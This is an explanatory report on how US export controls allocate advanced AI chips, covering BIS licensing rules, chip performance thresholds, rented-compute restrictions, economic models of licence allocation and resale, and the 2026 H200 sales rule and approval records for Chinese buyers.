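# How allocation mechanisms for export-controlled AI compute shape who uses it and for what

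## Who decides which buyers get controlled AI chips

Export controls on AI chips are laws that require sellers to get a government's permission before sending the most powerful AI processors to certain countries or companies. The United States runs the controls that matter most, because American firms, Nvidia above all, design most of the chips. It has never banned all exports of these chips, so somebody has to choose which foreign buyers get them. An allocation mechanism is the rule or practice used to make that choice. A government can judge applications one at a time, set a quota for each country, or strike a deal with another government. The importing country may also want a say. A chip maker with more orders than chips decides which customers to supply, and a company that cannot buy chips may still be able to rent time on someone else's.

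### What the controls are for

An AI accelerator is a processor that does a very large number of simple calculations at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed for video games. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), GPUs also suit AI because the core of AI work is multiplying matrices, and a GPU can do many of those multiplications in parallel where an ordinary processor cannot.

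A single AI chip is of little interest to national-security officials because developers train the most advanced models on large clusters of chips. US rules treat those clusters as necessary for that training, according to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, by the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Allocation decisions therefore cover how many chips a buyer gets as well as which buyers get them.

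The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that grants export licences, sets out its aims for the controls in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It imposed the first controls in October 2022 to slow China's military modernisation and surveillance programmes. It was particularly worried that models trained on these chips would help design advanced weapons, including weapons of mass destruction. It also wanted to avoid undercutting American technology leadership or interfering unduly with ordinary trade.

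These aims concern how people use chips, but officials can see very little of that at the point of sale. They can check a chip's specifications and look into the buyer, so they have to control use indirectly, by choosing who receives the chips. How well this works is an open question.

### Measuring a chip

US rules sort chips mainly by total processing performance, or TPP. Del Sozzo and colleagues give the formula:

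$$TPP = 2 \times MacTOPS \times b$$

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that the chip can do per second. The formula multiplies it by 2 because each operation is a multiplication plus an addition. *b* is the length in bits of the numbers. Chips can usually do about twice as many operations on numbers half as long, so multiplying by the length makes performance at different lengths comparable. If the results still differ, the highest one counts. MacTOPS must be measured on dense data, which excludes the extra speed some chips gain by skipping zeros.

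For a chip like Nvidia's H100, the product of the first two terms is the peak speed in teraflops (trillions of operations per second). The H100 reaches 989 teraflops with 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. Later sections use this figure to convert regulatory thresholds into H100 equivalents.

The original 2022 threshold of 4,800 comes to about 0.3 of an H100. For a whole shipment, exporters add up the TPP of every chip, as the copy of the regulations at CustomsMobile instructs, and the total is the aggregate TPP. The rule of November 2026 on rented computing power has a limit of 12 million aggregate TPP, or about 758 H100s. (The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) has a press estimate of about 750.)

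The conversion is rough because TPP measures peak arithmetic and leaves out memory, which can keep a chip from reaching that peak. It is still good enough to show how much a government's choice of export limit matters. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the best Nvidia chip in the United States had 23.6 times the TPP of the best one Nvidia could export under the 2025 rules. The gap fell to 3.54 times once Washington agreed to exports of the H200, a later chip with the same TPP as the H100.

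### Licences, lists and the agencies behind them

Under *Part 750*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulation on processing applications, an export licence covers only the items, end uses and parties that the applicant described. BIS can attach conditions to the licence and can revoke it without notice. A false statement in the application makes the licence void from the day it was issued.

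A licence exception lets any exporter who meets its conditions ship without applying for a licence. In October 2023, BIS created one called Notified Advanced Computing for certain chips below the top tier. Exporters who use it may have to notify BIS before shipping.

When an exporter needs a licence, the review policy determines how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) assesses the application. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses unless there is an exceptional reason to approve. Under case-by-case review, it judges each application on stated conditions, with no presumption either way. The policy also affects how many companies apply. When BIS moved some sales to China from presumption of denial to case-by-case review in January 2026, it expected about 100 more applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when refusal isn't the default (*Revision to License Review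 Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026).

The strictest controls apply to Country Group D:5, the destinations under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists China, Iran, North Korea and Belarus among them; Russia is also in the group. China here includes Hong Kong, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), and the chip rules treat Macau the same way. The restrictions also depend on who owns the buyer, so a company in Singapore whose ultimate parent is headquartered in Beijing faces the same restrictions as the parent.

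Of the two lists that name organisations, only the Entity List legally restricts exports. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, a listed organisation faces extra licence requirements and loses most licence exceptions, and its entry states how licence applications will be reviewed. The 1260H list, the Pentagon's register of alleged Chinese military companies, doesn't itself ban exports to them, so a company on it can still be a lawful buyer.

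BIS leads on licensing, but the Departments of Defense, Energy and State may review any application. BIS has nine days for initial processing, after which it may refer the application to them. They then have 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and BIS may treat silence as no objection. If the departments disagree, the chair of an interagency committee decides. A dissenting department can appeal to a higher committee that votes by majority, then to a board under the Secretary of Commerce, and finally to the President. The whole process has a limit of 90 days, not counting time spent checking the recipient or requesting assurances from its government.

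These checks depend on what the other departments know. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, has urged BIS to give them all the relevant information and to consult them before changing a licence's conditions, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Better Information Sharing Would Strengthen Export Controls, Report Says*. US law requires BIS to withhold certain licensing information unless release is in the national interest, with limited exceptions for congressional committees. This makes it hard for outsiders to establish who applied, who got a licence and on what terms.

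The writing of the rules doesn't have to follow the same path as the granting of licences. BIS announced the November 2026 rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Neither body is among the departments with a standing right to review applications. The law firm behind WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes the wording as a sign that the agencies were split over issuing the rule at all. ("Super Intelligence" is simply the current official term for artificial intelligence, under an executive order.)

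### The main changes since 2022

- October 2022: BIS required licences to send China chips that combined a TPP of at least 4,800 with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, near-copies of its restricted chips with slower connections.
- October 2023: BIS caught those chips too and extended licensing to 43 countries, by the count in Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*.
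- December 2024: BIS added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an accelerator, and made 140 Entity List designations, as Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* reports.
- January 2025: BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which combined worldwide licensing with quotas for many countries.
- January 2025: BIS also set out checks for chip factories and packaging firms, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).
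- May 2025: BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.
- September 2025: BIS extended Entity List restrictions to affiliates of certain listed organisations.
- November 2025: The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended the affiliates rule until 9 November 2026, unless it extended the suspension.
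- December 2025: The US government agreed to H200 exports to approved customers, in return for a 25% fee.
- January 2026: BIS adopted case-by-case review for H200-class chips bound for China.
- June 2026: The Commerce Department told Anthropic to get licences before giving any foreign person its two most advanced models, as Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, recount.
- November 2026: BIS restricted the renting of large amounts of computing power to companies from D:5 countries and Macau, added licence requirements for five more countries, and formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule.

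### One batch of chips, from factory to user

Suppose that a data-centre company in Malaysia orders 1,000 H100s, about 15.8 million TPP in all.

Nvidia decides first. If it has more orders than chips, it may serve another customer first. It can also change the product, as it did with the A800 and H800. A contract factory and a packaging firm produce Nvidia's chips, and they can refuse work too. Under the November 2026 rule, they need a licence to hand over certain advanced chips if the designer lacks "approved" or "authorized" status, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). This is more of a problem for some other designers, such as some in Israel, than for Nvidia.

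The US government decides next. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence for five countries: Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS can refuse a licence or approve the sale for one named facility and one stated purpose. It can also redirect chips without ruling on an application, because recipients with an American parent company are exempt if someone files the necessary reports. A seller in a hurry therefore has a reason to prefer an American cloud company's site in Malaysia to a local firm's.

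In July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry began requiring its own permits for all high-performance American AI chips entering or leaving the country, according to Wong in *Malaysia Tightens Rules on Movement of U.S.-Made AI Chips*. The ministry had been looking into press reports that a Chinese company was training language models on Nvidia-equipped servers in Malaysia. The permits let the ministry turn down buyers in Malaysia and give it a say over where the chips go next.

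The chips' owner can then use them, lease them or resell them. The original licence does not cover a sale to a new end user. But Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rules usually let an exporter replace the intermediate consignee, the firm that takes delivery along the way, with another in the same destination country without telling BIS.

The owner may have a cloud operator run the machines. The operator sells computing time to tenants and decides which ones to accept, how much to sell them and at what price. For years, the export controls largely did not cover this step. BIS had advised that supplying computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. Chinese companies that could not buy the chips could therefore rent them abroad, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*,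 a January 2025 discussion among chip-policy specialists, the analyst Dylan Patel named ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, as a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other clouds.

If the operator rents more than about 758 of the 1,000 chips to Chinese companies, the arrangement now needs a licence, unless it is for systems that only recommend products or content. The requirement can take effect long after delivery, since a change in use can bring chips already in a foreign data centre under it (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

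The last party is the tenant, who decides what the chips compute. The tenant might train a new model, run an existing one for paying customers, or do the work for someone else. BIS has tried to control work done for others. Holland & Knight note that the control extends to a tenant from an unrestricted country who trains models for a Chinese company, if the exporter has reason to know of it.

Every party on this path can refuse, and each can send the chips or their output somewhere the others did not intend, but they know different things. BIS has the most legal power over the batch but acts before the chips are switched on. Only the operator and the tenant can observe the work, or at least the customer. The November 2026 rule is meant to give exporters some of that knowledge. It requires them to ask data centres how they check their customers, and it presumes that an exporter knows of a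 prohibited use if the data centre won't answer. Exporters still rely largely on what data centres choose to tell them.

Three questions about the batch are easy to confuse: who receives the chips, what the recipients do with them and how safely, and how favouritism changes either answer. Favouritism here means allocation by connection, payment or political exchange instead of the stated criteria. Suppose BIS turns down the Malaysian company and licenses a nearby rival. If both would have rented the chips to the same tenant for the same work, the decision mainly moves profit from one firm to the other, whether the rival won on merit or through a friend in Washington. If the rival would accept a tenant that the Malaysian company would have turned away, the decision also changes how the chips are used.

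## When the choice of recipient changes how chips are used

Choosing between two applicants with different plans for the same chips may not change how the chips are used. If the winner can freely resell the chips or rent out time on them, whoever pays most will end up using them. Economists have good reasons for this argument, but it assumes that goods can be traded easily, which is only partly true of AI chips.

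An invented example shows when it holds and when it fails. A chip maker has one batch to sell, and three applicants want it. Applicant A is an online shop that would use the chips to recommend products. Applicant B is a frontier AI developer, a company that builds the most capable models. Applicant C has links to a military. The table shows, in millions of dollars, the most each would pay for the batch and the external harm its use would cause, meaning the damage to people outside the sale.

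| Applicant | Value to the applicant | External harm | Value minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (shopping recommendations) | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B (frontier AI developer) | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| C (military-linked buyer) | 12 | 20 | −8 |

Counting everyone's gains and losses, the best outcome is for A to have the chips. An auction would give them to C, who can outbid A at any price above 10. The world would then be 8 worse off than if nobody had used the chips.

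### Why the choice might affect only profits

The argument goes back to Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). In his example, a rancher's cattle stray onto a neighbour's farm, and a third steer would destroy another $3 of crops a year. If the law makes the rancher pay for damage, the third steer costs him $3. If it doesn't, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to do without the steer, so keeping it still costs him $3 in forgone payment. He therefore keeps the same number of cattle under either law, and the law determines only which neighbour pays the other.

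Medema (2020) gives a careful modern statement of this result, known as the Coase theorem. If people are rational and making deals costs nothing, resources end up in efficient use, no matter who held the rights at the start. They end up in the same use every time only if, roughly, people's wealth does not affect how much they value the resource or limit what they can offer for it.

Suppose the maker charges 8 for the batch, the government licenses A, and nothing prevents resale. C offers A 11. A would gain 2 by using the chips itself but gains 3 by selling them, so it sells. B would do the same. If the government licenses C directly, C keeps the whole gain of 4 instead of sharing it with a reseller. In every case, C uses the chips for military work. A lottery wouldn't prevent this, because A or B would sell to C if they won. If A had bribed an official to get the licence, it would still sell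 to C, and the bribe would come out of A's share of the gain.

Economists call this kind of profit a rent because it comes from holding a scarce permission rather than from producing anything. It differs from the fee a tenant pays for computing time, although a licence holder can collect the profit through such fees.

### What companies spend to win a licence

Choosing who receives the chips can be expensive even if it doesn't affect who uses them, because companies compete for the rent. Krueger worked out this cost for import licences in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974). Governments issue fewer import licences than companies want, as they do with chip licences.

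The form of the waste depends on the allocation rule. When officials hand out licences in proportion to factory capacity, firms have a reason to build plants they don't need. When every importer gets a share in proportion to its application, too many small importers enter the business. When officials use their own judgement, firms spend money on trips to the capital, bribes or jobs for officials' relatives. Bribery also wastes people's time, because if government posts bring in bribes, people will spend years qualifying for them or stay unemployed while they wait for one. A chip quota based on data-centre capacity could similarly encourage companies to construct buildings before they have a use for them.

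In Krueger's model, workers leave farming to chase licences until the average return has fallen to the farm wage. At that point:

$$R = w \times L_R$$

The total rent, *R*, equals the farm wage, *w*, times the number of people seeking rents, *L<sub>R</sub>*, which is the value of the work those people would otherwise have done. If three chip companies each spend 1 on lobbying for a licence worth 3, one of them comes out ahead, but together they gain nothing. According to the economics website Econlib, such spending can be rational for the firm and still be a pure loss to the economy.

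Krueger concluded that import licensing costs a country as much as a tariff that restricts imports equally, plus the value of the rents. She put those rents at 7.3% of India's national income in 1964. She estimated that import licences alone produced rents worth about 15% of Turkey's gross national product in 1968.

Both figures are rough. For Turkey, Krueger sampled about a tenth of imports and compared what the goods cost after duties with their wholesale price. She allowed a 50% markup for normal wholesaling costs and treated the rest of the gap as the value of the licence. The estimates also measure waste only to the extent that people compete for the rents. Krueger noted the awkward implication that a government may cause less waste by giving one importer a monopoly than by letting many compete, though it then openly favours someone.

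She also acknowledged that who gets a licence sometimes changes how licensing affects an economy's use of resources. With chips, this happens mainly because resale isn't free.

### How enforcement makes the choice matter

Coase recognized that trading takes time and money because the parties have to find each other, negotiate, write a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. If the time and expense outweigh the gains from the trade, they don't trade, and whoever first held the right keeps it. Dworczak and Muir (2023) restate the point for property rights in general, noting that who receives them affects how people share the gains and, when transactions are costly, also affects economic efficiency.

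These costs are a nuisance in most markets, but export controls create them on purpose. A ban on resale can make a sale from A to C too expensive to be worthwhile, even though the sale remains physically possible.

The chips are worth 10 to A, and C will pay at most 12, so the two have 2 to share. Let *p* be the probability that the authorities catch A, *L* what A loses if they do, and *t* the ordinary cost of arranging the deal. A will keep the chips if

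$$pL + t > v_C - v_A$$

where the right-hand side is C's value minus A's. If arranging the deal costs nothing, A's expected penalty, *pL*, has to exceed 2. With any smaller penalty, there is a price that leaves both companies better off even after A has allowed for the risk, and the chips leak to C.

The harm of 20 doesn't appear in this condition because neither A nor C bears it. An expected penalty just above 2 is enough to keep the batch with A, an outcome better by 18 than if C had it. But the penalty itself must be much larger if illegal resales are hard to detect. If the authorities catch one in ten, A must stand to lose more than 20. If they catch one in a hundred, it must stand to lose more than 200, which is twenty times what the batch is worth to it.

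At a price of 8, A gains 2 from every batch it buys and uses. If a violation would bar it from buying the next ten batches, it stands to lose about 20 on top of any fine. A shell company set up to buy a single batch has no future purchases to lose, so the threat of being barred won't deter it.

The authorities can also act against C. Suppose they have a probability *q* of seizing the chips before C uses them, and C can't get its money back. C will then pay only 12 × (1 − *q*). If *q* is above one in six, that is less than 10, and A won't sell even if it faces no penalty.

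The penalty needed to keep the chips from leaking also depends on how much the recipient values them. B values them at 9, so it will pass them to C unless the expected penalty exceeds 3. If A had ordered more than it could use and valued an extra batch at only 4, the expected penalty would have to exceed 8. A government that sends chips to harmless buyers with little use for them therefore relies heavily on enforcement.

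Weak enforcement can even block harmless trades while allowing harmful ones. Suppose that B has the licence and any resale carries an expected penalty of 2.5. Selling to A would be better for everyone, but A and B would gain only 1 between them, so they don't trade. B and C would gain 3, so they do. If the penalty rises above 3, B keeps the chips, which is much better than C having them but still 5 worse than the best outcome. Strict enforcement keeps the chips with the government's first choice of recipient, even when that choice is wrong. Officials could let B apply for permission to resell, but that only works if they can tell A from C.

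So allocation governs use only as far as enforcement keeps the chips where the government sent them. The same is true of computing time. If A keeps the chips in its own data centre and rents them to C, A and C still have 2 to share, but nobody has to move any hardware, and where the rental is lawful the expected penalty is zero. During the years when US controls largely did not cover rented computing power, the market in computing time was closer to Coase's costless trading than the market in chips was.

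### When the harm falls on outsiders

External harm is not enough by itself to make the choice of recipient matter. In Coase's example, the damaged crops are an external harm, and the farmer and the rancher deal with it by bargaining. If the people C would hurt could bargain just as easily, they would pay up to 20 to prevent a resale that is worth only 2 to A and C, so the chips would end up with A whoever got the licence.

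Chips are different because the companies can easily make deals with each other, but the potential victims can't join in. A new weapon might harm many people, most of whom don't know they are at risk, so they can't pool their money to outbid C. Coase thought regulation was particularly likely to help when the harm affects many people, as factory smoke does. But regulators make mistakes and come under political pressure, and he thought the cost of regulating would often exceed the gain.

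*Resale Markets and the Assignment of Property Rights* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 1999) models the resale of an item whose use harms others, when owners can't commit to what they will do later. It shows that the identity of the first owner can be irrelevant to who finally uses the item, even when transaction costs prevent an efficient outcome. In the working-paper version, where everyone knows everyone else's values, total welfare is the same whoever owns the item first, although it may be lower than it could have been. Likewise, in the three-applicant example, if companies can resell freely, the chips reach C whoever receives them first. That result is bad because of the external harm, but the choice of first recipient changes it only if something gets in the way of resale.

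*How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) analyzes what a seller would do if the people who feared a sale could pay to prevent it. It starts with the example of Ukraine, which inherited 176 intercontinental missiles when the Soviet Union broke up. Several countries were interested in buying weapons or fissionable material from Ukraine. The United States and Russia had no use for the missiles but badly wanted to keep them from spreading. Ukraine agreed to become a non-nuclear state and began dismantling its arsenal. In 1994, it received $350 million from the United States towards the dismantling and another $350 million in economic aid.

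In the model, buyer *i* gains π<sub>i</sub> from owning the item, and each other buyer *j* then suffers a harm of α<sub>ij</sub>. If the seller knows all these figures and can commit to a plan, it earns most by selling to the buyer with the highest value of

$$\pi_i - \sum_{j \neq i} \alpha_{ij}$$

A sale's net benefit to the group is the buyer's own gain minus the harm to everyone else. If this is negative for every buyer, the seller should keep the item. Either way, a seller who cares only about revenue produces the best outcome for the group. The seller does this by threatening each buyer that, if they refuse to take part, the item will go to whichever other buyer would hurt them most. Buyers will pay to avoid this, so the seller can collect money even from those who get nothing.

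Suppose that, besides the three applicants, there is a neighbouring state that has no use for the chips but suffers all the external harm. The seller's best plan is to sell to A for 10 and charge the neighbour 20 for not selling to C. This earns 30, whereas an ordinary auction would earn slightly more than 10 and deliver the chips to C. If C were the only applicant, the seller would keep the chips and still collect 20 from the neighbour. Ukraine's position was similar, because the harm other countries feared was large compared with what the weapons were worth to any buyer.

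The plan comes close to extortion, since the neighbour ends up no better off than if C had bought the chips. A government with legal authority over the chip maker can get the same result by forbidding the sale, without paying. The ban in effect makes the seller behave as if it bore the harm itself. Such a seller would want at least 20 from C, and C will pay only 12. Jehiel and colleagues mention the case of a seller who suffers from the sale but leave it aside, because they are mainly interested in how buyers affect one another.

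Their auction resists collusion between buyers only if they can't pay each other, perhaps because the penalties for collusion are high. A resale from A to C would undo the seller's plan in much the same way. So even an auction designed with the harm in mind, like an export licence, needs someone to police what buyers do afterwards.

### When buyers hide their plans

So far, we have assumed that everyone knows what each applicant would do with the chips. In practice, C can claim to be a shopping company. A government might hope to design an auction, or a menu of fees and conditions, that would lead C to reveal its actual plans.

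Jehiel and colleagues model a sale in which only the buyers know how much harm they would cause. They prove that in any scheme that gives buyers a reason to tell the truth, a buyer's chance of winning can't depend on the harm it reports, because that harm falls on other people and doesn't change what the buyer is willing to pay. If two buyers would gain equally from the chips but only one is dangerous, any offer that attracts one will also attract the other, so no set of offers can separate them.

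The seller then has to rely on the average harm it expects. In one numerical example, each of two buyers has a value between 0 and 1 and would do between 0 and 1 of harm to the other by winning, with every figure equally likely. The seller earns most by selling to the buyer with the higher value, provided it is above 0.75, compared with 0.5 if there were no harm. The higher cut-off makes sales less frequent but doesn't reduce the average harm per sale. A buyer with a value of 0.8 who would do harm of 1 can still win, even though the sale leaves the two buyers 0.2 worse off in total, while a buyer with a value of 0.7 who would do no harm can't.

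This proof applies only to what a government can learn from bids and questionnaires. Officials can still find out more by checking who owns a company, visiting its data centre or using intelligence. The proof also assumes that no contract can control the harm once the buyer has the item. Jehiel and colleagues doubt that such contracts would last, because the seller and buyer could later agree to drop terms that protect only other people. Conditions in an export licence are harder to drop because the companies can't waive them themselves, but they affect what a buyer does only if the authorities have some chance of discovering a breach.

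Officials can accept more doubt about a buyer when chips are less scarce. Suppose they trust A, and a stranger offers 12 for the same batch. The stranger is either harmless or C in disguise. If the probability that it is C is *r*, the expected value of selling to it, after subtracting the harm, is 12 − 20*r*. This beats A's 10 only if *r* is below 10%. If there were enough chips for everyone, selling to the stranger would not take any from A, so the sale would be worthwhile whenever *r* is below 60%.

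B's application should also be judged differently when chips are plentiful. Its use is worth 5 after subtracting the harm, which is a reason to approve it. In the original example, B should lose out only because A could make better use of the same batch.

### What the example leaves out

No official could know C's external harm as precisely as the table suggests. The figure of 20 might represent a 1% chance of damage worth 2,000. Someone who put the chance at 0.1% would estimate the harm at 2, and C would then be as good a recipient as A. People can easily disagree by a factor of ten about the probability of something that has never happened, and here that is enough to change the ranking.

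Buyers can also use one batch for several purposes. Suppose A's chips sit idle a quarter of the time, and C would pay 3 for those hours. A gives up nothing by renting them out, so it gains the full 3. An expected penalty of 2.5 would deter A from selling the batch but not from renting out the idle time, even though C would be doing some of the same work. A could also start developing frontier models itself. It would then cause the kind of harm expected from B without transferring any chips, so a ban on resale wouldn't apply.

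Substitutes can reduce what C will pay for the original chips, but they can also reduce the harm that refusing it a licence prevents. Suppose C can buy weaker chips elsewhere for 4 and get 9 worth of use from them, a gain of 5. It will now pay no more than 7 for the original batch, so A will keep the batch without any threat of a penalty. But if C would do 15 of harm with the weaker chips, refusing it a licence prevents only 5 of the original 20. A may also supply substitutes by selling its old chips when it receives new ones.

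The table gives a foreign company's profit the same weight as anyone else's, but a government may not. If the exporting country counts only the price its chip maker receives, minus the harm, a price of 8 gives scores of 8 for A, 4 for B and −12 for C. The ranking stays the same, but if A and B had been closer in the table, ignoring what the chips were worth to the buyers could easily have reversed their order.

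The example also assigns a single level of harm to each kind of work. Two frontier developers might both value the batch at 9, but one might secure its models against theft and test them for dangerous abilities while the other does neither. If the first causes external harm of 1 and the second causes 4, choosing the first reduces harm by 3, although both would use the chips to train the same sort of model.

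## Case-by-case licences for sales to China

In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China. Five weeks later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule for approving these sales. Since 15 January 2026, BIS has reviewed licence applications case by case for the H200, AMD's MI325X and weaker chips bound for China or Macau, provided the exporter meets a list of conditions. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, argued that controlled H200 sales would strengthen the American technology industry, according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026).

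Meeting the conditions only gets an application considered. BIS and the other departments that review it can still refuse it, and the rule includes no way to rank two companies that both qualify.

BIS issued the rule without asking for public comment, as export control law allows. But two of the buyers, Alibaba and ByteDance, sent edits to the planned sale conditions through Nvidia, according to a congressional summary of testimony by Nvidia's top lawyer, reported in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*.

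### Which chips and routes qualify

A chip has to stay under two limits. Its TPP must be below 21,000, about 1.3 times that of an H100 or H200. Its total DRAM bandwidth, the speed at which it exchanges data with its memory, must be below 6,500 gigabytes per second. TPP doesn't account for memory, and the bandwidth limit partly makes up for that. The limit covers memory both inside and outside the chip's package, so a designer can't get under it by moving the memory.

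Exporters must report how fast a chip can exchange data with other chips, but the rule does not limit that speed. The 2022 controls did, and Nvidia avoided them by giving the A800 and H800 slower connections.

The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. Nvidia therefore can't design a new chip for China and have it considered on the same terms.

Case-by-case review covers only exports from the United States. A shipment straight from a factory in Taiwan to China would still face a presumption of denial. Dhar explains in *Nvidia asked to sell chips to companies tied to Chinese military* that Nvidia's H200s therefore have to pass through the United States on their way to China. The detour lets the US government have the chips tested and charge a tariff on them.

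BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' facilities outside China and Macau. A company in Beijing can therefore be an acceptable customer at home but face almost certain refusal if it wants the same chips for a data centre in Malaysia.

### What the exporter must certify

The exporter must certify that its application meets nine requirements. If it neither provides the certification nor commits to providing it before shipping, BIS goes back to the presumption of denial.

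Several requirements limit volume. One of them caps the amount of a product that China and Macau together may receive at half the amount US customers have received for use in the United States. The US total is counted from the first commercial shipment to the date of the licence application. The rule's introduction describes the cap as a limit on product shipped, while the regulation uses aggregate total processing performance (TPP). The two measures give the same result if every unit has the same TPP.

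Each product has its own cap, so the total China can buy grows as more products qualify. A chip made only for China would have a cap of zero, because the cap is half of the product's US sales.

The exporter must also certify that sales to China won't delay any existing or new US order for any of its advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times. Nvidia, for example, can't delay an American customer's order for a newer model in order to ship H200s to China. The exporter also can't use factory capacity for China that would otherwise have gone to similar or more advanced chips for US users. BIS would find the capacity condition hard to check without the company's help, because it would have to know what the factories would have made instead.

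Other requirements concern the buyer. The exporter must confirm that no party to the sale is on the Entity List or under certain sanctions, and that none is a military or military-intelligence user. The buyer must explain how it screens its own customers. If the buyer plans to rent out computing power, BIS must receive a list of the intended remote users from China, Macau, Russia and five other countries. For a Chinese cloud company, that list could include most of its customers. The exporter must also describe the site's physical security, although the rule sets no minimum standard for it.

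The restrictions on use cover military work and nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons. A company that rents out computing power must also promise not to pass on the weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) of a model trained on the chips to any user not disclosed on the licence, unless BIS agrees. Taken literally, this would stop the company from publishing such a model for anyone to download. Other companies don't have to make this promise.

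Finally, an independent laboratory in the United States must test every shipment, though it may test only a sample of the chips. The laboratory can't have a financial stake in the sale or a Chinese parent company. BIS announced that the tests would verify "performance and security", but the rule lists only performance measurements. These can be used to detect chips more powerful than the licence allows, but not to identify who will use the chips.

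The table sorts the main conditions by what they control.

| Condition | What it controls | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on TPP and memory bandwidth | Product | Laboratory tests |
| 50% cap | Volume | Exporter's US sales figures |
| No delay to US orders or loss of factory capacity | Volume | Exporter's order and production data |
| No Entity List or military parties | Choice of buyer | Exporter's confirmation |
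| Site security | Choice of buyer | Exporter's description |
| Screening and disclosure of remote users | Choice of buyer and use | Buyer's procedures and customer list |
| No military or weapons work | Use | Exporter's confirmation |
| No transfer of model weights to undisclosed users | Use | Cloud company's assurance, through the exporter |

BIS can check the certifications by any method, but the laboratory test is the only independent check the rule requires for every shipment. Officials start from what the companies tell them about the buyer's identity and plans.

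In the earlier example, the rule should keep chips from applicant C, the military-linked buyer, if officials recognise the link. It doesn't distinguish A, the online shop, from B, the frontier AI developer, because training a frontier model is not a prohibited use, even though models that could help design weapons were among BIS's original concerns about these chips. Both companies can qualify, and the choice between them is up to officials.

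### The 25% charge

The rule contains no charge on sales, although Eastland and Ford, in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*, list the government's 25% cut among the rule's conditions. The charge comes from a separate presidential proclamation. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes it as a 25% tariff on imports of covered chips meant for customers outside the United States. Trump had originally spoken of 25% of sales revenue.

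The government probably had a legal reason for using a tariff. The Export Control Reform Act, the main US law on export controls, forbids fees for submitting, processing or considering a licence application. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* suggests that a tariff may let the government take its share without breaking that ban, because most of Nvidia's chips come from abroad. The *congressional letter on nvidia ai chips* from the Office of Representative Amo argues that the announced collection is likely illegal anyway, and that it gives the government a financial reason to approve more chips than is good for national security.

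A flat tariff doesn't help officials choose safer buyers. Suppose the three applicants in the earlier example must pay a price of 8 plus a charge of 2. B, the frontier developer, values the chips at 9 and drops out. A values them at 10 and breaks even. C, the military-linked buyer, still gains 2 and stays in. With different numbers the charge could exclude C, but only if C valued the chips least.

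The tariff moves some of the profit from scarce licences to the Treasury. That should leave companies with less to compete for and reduce the wasteful spending that Krueger described. But it also gives the government a financial stake in the volume of sales it allows.

### The licence records

On 19 November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee published BIS's records of applications to sell Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies. Such records are normally confidential, but the committee's chairman, Brian Mast, released them under the Export Control Reform Act on the ground that withholding them was contrary to the national interest.

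In records from December 2025 to 11 May 2026, companies had asked to sell 3,444,160 chips and BIS had approved 879,868 of them, or 25.5%, across 21 applications, according to HeadTopics' *US-Exportgenehmigungen*, a German news summary. The other 74.5% were not necessarily refused. BIS was still approving buyers in July, when a unit of the telecoms company ZTE and two other Chinese firms were among the latest to get approval, according to Shepardson and Freifeld.

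The next table lists the largest approvals for which news reports name the buyer. It combines figures from Hindustan Times (2026) and EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) and counts subsidiaries with their parent companies. A dash means no reported approval.

| Buyer | Nvidia chips | AMD chips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 | 150,000 |
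| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 | 150,000 |
| Didi | 24,780 | 75,000 | 99,780 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | – | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | – | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | – | 43,000 |
| BYD | 4,000 | – | 4,000 |

These come to 596,780 chips, about two-thirds of the approved total. Tencent, Baidu and BYD got everything they asked for, according to Eastland and Ford. Alibaba got 75,000 of the about 950,000 chips it asked for, or 8%.

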